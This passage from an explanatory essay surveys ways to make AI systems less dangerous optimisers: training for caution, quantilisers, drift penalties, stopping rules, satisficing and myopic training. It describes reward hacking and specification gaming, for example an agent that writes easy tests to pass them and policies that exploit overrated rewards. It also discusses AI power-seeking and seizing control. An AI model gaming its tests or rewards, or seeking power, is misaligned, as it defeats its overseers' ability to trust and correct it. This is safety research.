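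The training made the models substantially more cautious. On the standard menus, the Gemma models nearly matched the copies that had the constitution in their instructions, but the Qwen models improved much less. When the researchers changed the format, for example by hiding the decision inside a larger task, the best Qwen versions chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for Qwen models trained directly on menus. On Gemma, training on menus worked at least as well. Statements about what kind of agent the model is worked better than rules for specific situations, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

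As a side effect, all four models became more likely to choose quick rewards over larger later ones. This could weaken the proposal, because a system that discounts the future more heavily will place less value on a promise to pay in five years. The larger Gemma model was also too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right *degree* of caution. General knowledge scores barely changed, and the models' tendency to seek power shifted only modestly.

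These results show that developers can instil a broad attitude to risk in mid-sized models, at least on hypothetical questions. A real chance to seize control would be very different from anything in the training, and nobody can safely test a model by giving it one. Thornley and MacAskill report early experiments in which caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones, but the models in these experiments also had nothing to gain by rebelling.

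### Whose attitude to risk?

AI systems also take risks on other people's behalf. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, argues that whether such a system should be cautious depends on whom it acts for. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, points out that most people are at least moderately risk-averse. That might be a reason to make the systems that act for them cautious too.

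Suppose an automated rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. If every life counts equally, going to the second accident has the higher expected value, at 1.5 lives saved rather than one. But many thoughtful people would choose to save one person for certain, and Thoma thinks this is neither irrational nor immoral.

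Suppose the centre's designers have to decide a hundred such cases at once. The cautious policy saves 100 people. The risky one saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100, so caution looks unreasonable to the designers.

The same thing happens with self-driving cars. A car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. A driver might well stay in the lane to rule out two deaths. Over 100,000 such cases, staying in the lane kills about 300 people and changing lanes kills about 200.

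If the system stands in for an individual user, it should sometimes be cautious, and perhaps let the user choose how cautious, but the combined results for all users will almost certainly be worse. If it stands in for its designers or regulators, it should be risk-neutral, but it will then make choices that many users would reject, in matters that people used to decide for themselves. Thoma doesn't think sharing responsibility between the two groups solves the problem, because each could fairly object to being blamed for a choice that makes sense only from the other's position.

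CARA makes this conflict sharper. Suppose a rescue centre used a CARA function over lives saved, with a = 0.5. It would value the risky rescue at 0.98 lives, so it would save the one person for certain. Over a hundred such rescues, it would still choose 100 lives for certain over an average of 150. The consistency that stops a system from finding reasons to abandon caution would therefore lead the centre to save about 50 fewer people on average.

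Thornley and MacAskill can reply that they want caution only about the system's own resources. They note that hedge funds design bonuses so that traders who are careful with their own money take more risk with the fund's, and developers could do the same for AI. Developers could then choose the system's attitude to risk in rescues separately. But in Dhoot and colleagues' experiments, the caution that the Gemma models learned in training also spread, more weakly, to decisions about lives saved and about another person's money.

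## Is it safer to maximise less, or not to maximise?

A designer who can't repair the utility function can change how the system uses it. A delivery robot might pick a good plan at random, lose points for behaving unusually, stop optimising before errors in its objective make the results worse, or aim for a moderate score. These methods can limit the damage from errors that nobody has found, but they all give up some performance.

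### Drawing from the best few

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantiliser*. It needs a utility function and a *base distribution*, a source of actions that people already trust, such as what a person would do in the same job. The designer chooses a fraction q. The quantiliser ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q of the base distribution, and picks one of those actions at random.

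Suppose the delivery firm has 10,000 plans that human dispatchers made, and sets q at 0.01. The robot picks one at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans. If the top plan goes through the hospital, a full maximiser picks it every time, but the quantiliser picks it one time in 100.

The general bound follows from the same reasoning. Let D(a) be the chance that the base distribution produces action a, Q(a) the chance that the quantiliser picks it, and h(a) the harm it does that the utility function misses. Keeping only the best fraction q makes each surviving action at most 1/q times as likely as before, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Therefore

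expected harm = Σ Q(a) × h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × h(a)

If one in 10,000 of the dispatchers' plans leads to a disaster and q is 0.01, the robot causes a disaster at most one time in 100. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous plan is in the top 1%. The limit holds even if nobody knows what is wrong with the utility function. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, no other method that keeps harm within this limit does better.

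The price is a lower score. Suppose the plans' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a disaster costs 100 points:

| q | Chance of disaster, at most | Average score | Guaranteed average after disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.75 | 1.65 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 10 | 3.37 | −6.63 |
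| 0.0001 | certain | 3.96 | −96.04 |

With q at 1, the robot imitates the dispatchers. The best guarantee, about 1.9, comes from a q of about 0.03. To find that q, the firm has to know how often its dispatchers cause disasters and how bad those are. If the plans all scored about the same, the robot would do best to imitate, because it would gain little by departing from what people do, as the essay *When to use quantilization* points out.

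Nobody can predict which of the 100 plans the robot will draw if it is a quantiliser, but the plan will be one that a dispatcher might have made. With a maximiser, the firm could predict a quick delivery but not the route through the wards.

### When the bound fails

The bound assumes that the utility function never underrates an action by much. Suppose some of the dispatchers' fast plans do harm, but their slow plans include a visit to a housebound customer, which does enough good to make up for that harm on average. A quantiliser that ranks plans by speed keeps the harmful fast plans but drops the slow ones, which include the visits that offset the harm.

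*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that if the hidden benefits and hidden harms can both be of any size, only imitation has a guarantee. If the harms have a limit but the benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full maximisation, not from a quantiliser.

Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people playing. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its proxy rewarded leaning forward, so the maximiser leaned until it fell over. In another, a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers and collected points indefinitely. The quantilisers beat the maximisers on all three tasks, but a quantiliser clearly beat imitation only on the hopping task, with q at 0.01. On the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than imitation, even though pinball was the only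 task where the theory offered a guarantee. One reason may be a lack of data, since the best 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

### Choosing the base

*Embedded Agency* compares quantilising to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. This is safe even if you can't tell whether any particular apple is good, as long as you know that most of the heap is. The essay also raises the question of where such trusted distributions come from.

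Human behaviour is the obvious base for a quantiliser, but the cap that makes harmful actions rare also makes brilliant ones rare. If a person would think of a certain cure for a disease one time in a million, a quantiliser with q at 0.01 proposes it at most one time in 10,000. Random behaviour is no better as a base. Nearly all random motor commands make a robot twitch, so the best 1% of them still deliver nothing. If q is small enough to leave only successful deliveries, 1/q is so large that the bound on harm is useless.

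Repeated choices cause another problem, which MIRI's summary also mentions. Suppose a dispatcher would block the hospital's ambulance bay only by making three odd choices in a row, each with a chance of one in 100. The dispatcher would do this one time in a million. If the odd choice scores highest at every step, a quantiliser with q at 0.01 makes that choice 100 times as likely each time, which raises its chance from one in 100 to certainty, so the quantiliser always blocks the bay.

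The robot could instead draw a plan for the whole day. The bound would then apply to the day, so the robot would block the bay at most one day in 10,000. But over 100 independent trips, drawing a whole day from the top 1% of days gains only about 27 points in the units of the table, compared with 267 from drawing each trip from its own top 1%.

If each step does separate harm, the harms add up instead of multiplying, and the robot can safely choose step by step. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilising to long tasks under an assumption of this kind, and shows that computing the resulting policy is not much harder than computing an ordinary optimal one. The ambulance bay example breaks the assumption, because three choices that are harmless separately are harmful together. How to set the cut-off is also unsolved. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017)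 studies quantilising agents whose reward signal is faulty, but leaves open how an agent could adjust its cut-off as it learns.

### Quantilisers and power

MIRI's summary argues that a quantiliser is less likely than a maximiser to seize resources, provided that doing so is very unusual under the base distribution. This condition matters because many ways of choosing, including some that don't involve maximising, lead towards power for most utility functions, as Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

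One example uses the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the player can die at once, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and these endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A *satisficer* accepts any ending above a threshold, here 3, and picks at random among the acceptable ones. In two of the six possible orders, death is worth 0, so the satisficer always survives. In the other four, death is one of two acceptable endings, so it survives half the time. Averaged over all six orders, it survives two times in three. So does a maximiser, a player that picks an ending at random, and even a player that tries to get the *lowest* utility. They all tend to survive because two of the three endings require staying alive.

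Turner and Tadepalli prove the same tendency to seek power for quantilisers, but only when the base distribution makes every outcome equally likely. If the base is human behaviour and people rarely seize power, the 1/q bound still applies. Any protection against power-seeking therefore has to come from the base, not from choosing at random among the better options. Thorstad's objection also applies, since counting shuffled utility functions doesn't show what a system with a particular utility function will do.

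Turner and Tadepalli call a system *retargetable* if changing its goal can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. A Pac-Man player that always walks into the ghost isn't retargetable and has no tendency to seek power, but it isn't useful. They speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful, and so more likely to produce systems that seek power.

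### Paying for unusual behaviour

The penalty that developers put on a language model for drifting from its original behaviour is a softer restraint. The new policy π maximises

E[U] − β × KL(π, π₀)

where U is the reward model's score, π₀ is the old policy, KL is the divergence between the two, and β sets the price of drifting away from the old behaviour. With a high β the model hardly changes, and as β approaches 0 the model becomes a plain maximiser.

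A quantiliser limits how much more likely *any* action can become. The KL divergence is an average, so a huge increase in a rare answer's probability barely affects it. Raising an answer's probability from one in a trillion to one in a thousand adds only about 0.02 (0.001 × log(1,000,000,000)). A quantiliser with q at 0.01 could raise the same answer's probability to at most one in 10 billion.

This gap makes the penalty ineffective when errors are heavy-tailed, because a policy can get a huge average reward from rare, wildly overrated answers while barely diverging from the original model. Kwa and colleagues call it "catastrophic Goodhart" when such a policy is no more useful than the original model. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true value, and answers can be arbitrarily good, lowering β raises the true value without limit.

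Kwa and colleagues also searched for text that one reward model would score too highly. If a language model used the best text they found in 1% of its answers, the divergence would rise by about 13 but the average reward by less than 0.03. So the exploit would add too little reward to offset the penalty for divergence, at least with that reward model. A developer can also rule out catastrophic Goodhart by capping the reward. Even so, they conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why training on flawed rewards has worked as well as it has.

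Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a stricter penalty in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from the idea that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the true reward in ordinary behaviour. In traffic, for example, a higher average speed usually means shorter commutes. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward under a base policy, such as normal human driving. By their definition, reward hacking happens when optimising such a proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves.

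Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with it. A change in behaviour can raise the average error by at most √χ², where the chi-squared divergence χ² is another measure of the distance between two distributions. This gives a guarantee:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r

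Suppose the correlation r is 0.8, so that √(1 − r²) is 0.6. If a new policy raises the proxy by 2 and χ² is 4, the true reward rises by at least (2 − 1.2)/0.8, or 1. If the same proxy gain requires a much larger departure from the base policy, so that χ² is 16, the true reward may fall by as much as 0.5. A proxy that correlates better with the true reward needs a weaker penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the required strength as √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. The square root is 0.6 at a correlation of 0.8 and 0.14 at 0.99.

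The chi-squared divergence increases sharply when rare answers become much more likely, a change that barely affects the KL divergence. Raising an answer's probability from one in a trillion to one in a thousand adds about a million to the chi-squared divergence.

Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty so that it compares how much time the two policies spend in each situation, as well as what they do there. The usual penalty compares only their actions in each situation. Suppose the robot makes one unusual turn into the hospital and then drives normally through the wards. The usual penalty applies only to the turn, while the new one applies to every moment the robot spends inside.

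They tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin doses and a language model. In all four, optimising the proxy without a penalty led to a lower true reward than the base policy's, and penalising situations led to a higher true reward than penalising actions. The chi-squared penalty often did better than the KL penalty, and its results were less sensitive to the penalty's strength.

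The guarantee requires a value for r, which a designer can't estimate without some way to judge the true reward on ordinary behaviour. The system must also estimate how unusual its own behaviour is, and Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to do this. Finally, the method penalises good ideas that the base policy would never have tried as heavily as bad ones.

### Knowing when to stop

A designer can also stop optimising early. The "Goldilocks" theorem guarantees that a little optimisation of *some* proxy helps, but it does not establish how much is safe for the designer's own proxy. Jacek Karwowski and colleagues worked out a stopping rule in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*.

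The stopping rule treats each policy as a point and each reward function as a direction, so that a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction. The designer doesn't know the true reward's direction, but assumes that it is within some angle θ of the proxy's. At first, training moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction. When the policy reaches the edge of the set of possible policies, it has to turn and follow the edge. If it turns by an angle φ, its path may be up to θ + φ away from the true reward's direction. The true reward rises as long as that total is below 90 degrees, so training should stop when the total reaches 90. If θ is 30 degrees, training stops once the policy has turned by 60.

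The stopping rule has to allow for the worst possible true reward within an angle θ of the proxy. If the actual true reward is closer to the proxy, training stops while the true reward is still rising. The designer must also know θ, which is no easier than knowing a correlation.

Neth's "chill optimisation" needs less mathematics but closer monitoring. People build the best proxy they can, let a system optimise it, and stop the system when things start getting worse. Then they look for a better proxy and try again. They need to tell whether true utility is rising or falling, but they don't have to measure it.

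Even that can be hard, because a delivery firm that rewards speed may not hear about damaged parcels until customers open them weeks later. Complaints might also rise because of a hard winter, or fall for unrelated reasons while the robots are getting worse. And true utility may drop from the first step, leaving the firm slightly worse off than if it had done nothing. The method suits the website that gradually gave its users less variety, because true utility fell slowly from its peak. It is much less suitable for the power grid, where using the disastrous plan once could black out the country before anyone stopped the system.

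Stopping early also does little to make the system more predictable. The finished system differs from the original but doesn't maximise its objective, so its designers have to test it to find out what it does.

### Aiming for a range

Satisficing, the oldest alternative to maximising, dates from the economist Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s. Its weakness is that a satisficer accepts any option that meets its threshold, however extreme. A maximiser would meet any threshold that can be met, so a satisficer might build one to do its job, as MIRI's summary notes. A quantiliser, which picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution of human actions, would build a maximiser at most 1/q times as often as the people whose actions make up that distribution.

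A high threshold also selects for errors. In the delivery plan example, where a rare bug adds 1,000 points to a plan's score, a satisficer with a threshold of 4 would pick a buggy plan 76% of the time. If it also refused scores above 5, it would almost never pick one, because the bug pushes the score far above that limit. An upper limit doesn't protect against an error that adds only a point or two.

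Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, built an algorithm that aims for a range on several measures at once and never combines them into a single score. It works like this:

1. People state which average totals they would accept, such as deliveries that take 20 to 22 minutes and cost under $3. The accepted totals form the system's *aspiration set*.
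2. The system works out which average totals it could still achieve from its present position.
3. It picks an action freely. If that action would pull the average out of the set, the system mixes it with another that pulls the other way.
4. After each step, it gives itself a new target for the rest of the task, chosen so that the average over everything that might have happened stays in the original set.

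Suppose the robot freely picks a route that takes 15 minutes. It can meet its target average of 20 minutes by taking that route two-thirds of the time and a 30-minute route the rest of the time.

If the aspiration set is achievable and the system's model of the world is right, the algorithm is certain to meet it. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of possible steps between states, and no faster than a fixed power of the number of measures. The exception is the initial search for a few reference policies, which has no proven time limit but was fast in simulations. The proof covers finite tasks in which the system never returns to an earlier state. Early experiments suggest that a system could learn its reference policies instead of calculating them, at least with a single measure.

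The guarantee covers only averages, and the robot in the example never makes a trip of 20 to 22 minutes. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that keep the totals from varying much. People can also use the probability of an event as one of the measures. For example, they could require a vehicle to have at least a 0.6 probability of arriving and at most a 0.05 probability of spending too long in unsafe zones. No utility function over outcomes can express that arrival requirement exactly, so in this case a system that doesn't maximise can follow its instructions more closely than one that does.

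Because many actions satisfy the target, the system can also take safety into account when choosing among them. It could favour actions close to what people usually do, or avoid positions from which a fault could cause disorder in its surroundings. Dima and colleagues advise against maximising these safety scores, which are also proxies. They suggest that the system should only lean towards actions that score well.

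The firm can predict the robot's average times and costs, but not its routes. The robot might still cut through the hospital, since its measures don't include the effect on patients, but it has no particular reason to when many other routes would also meet its targets.

### Coherent only within a task

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests another way to avoid building a maximiser of everything, by building tools whose preferences are coherent only within a task. A route planner could rank every route for a parcel and pick the best one, but have no preference about whether the firm buys more robots or asks it to plan another trip. Its preferences would have gaps like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album only outside that task.

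Such a planner has no reason to gather money or computing power for later tasks. The firm can also test it thoroughly, because it only has to be predictable over a narrow range of situations. But within its task it is still a full maximiser, so it will choose the route through the hospital if its criteria leave out the patients.

It may also be hard to keep tasks separate. A firm might connect a planner, a purchasing tool and a hiring tool to a manager program that maximises profit, and the combined system could then pursue profit across all three tasks. The firm would have a reason to do this, because tools without a common rate for trading off their goals can miss changes that would improve results for every goal, as Wentworth and Lorell's delivery system missed gains in both speed and safety.

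### Would competition undo the restraint?

A restrained system scores lower on its own objective, so a firm that uses one may lose business to a rival that doesn't. The restraint is also easy to loosen, since lowering q is enough to turn a quantiliser into a near-maximiser.

Competition sometimes favours the firm that optimises less, because its product is better when a proxy fails in ways that customers notice. Developers of language models penalise drift partly because a model that has learned to exploit its reward model gives noticeably bad answers. The pressure to optimise more is strongest when the harm is rare or falls on someone else. In the table for the quantiliser, a firm that bears the whole cost of a disaster gets its best guarantee with a q of about 0.03, which limits the chance of a disaster to about one in 300. If other people bear nine-tenths of the cost, the firm's best q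 falls to about 0.003, and the limit rises to about one in 30. A rule that made the firm pay the whole cost would remove this difference, but only if the firm could afford to pay.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, argues that a general limit on optimisation is probably not worthwhile, because it makes a system worse at planning everything, including the harmless parts of its work. This objection is stronger against a small, uniform reduction in effort than against a penalty that mainly affects behaviour far from the base. But a system that has to surpass people will need to behave in ways they never have, and such a penalty could limit that behaviour too.

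The plan is more favourable to limiting how far ahead a system optimises. Suppose an AI agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If training rewards the agent for passing the tests, it has a reason to write easy ones. In *myopic* training, an overseer instead judges each step by how good it looks at the time, and nothing that happens later affects the reward for that step. Writing easy tests then earns no extra reward. The plan cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, including one with a similar example, in which this method prevented reward hacking that takes several steps. The agent can still optimise each step without limit, so myopic training may reduce performance less than a general limit on optimisation would. But the overseer has to recognise a good step without seeing where it leads, and any strategy whose value only shows later will look no better than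 an ordinary one.
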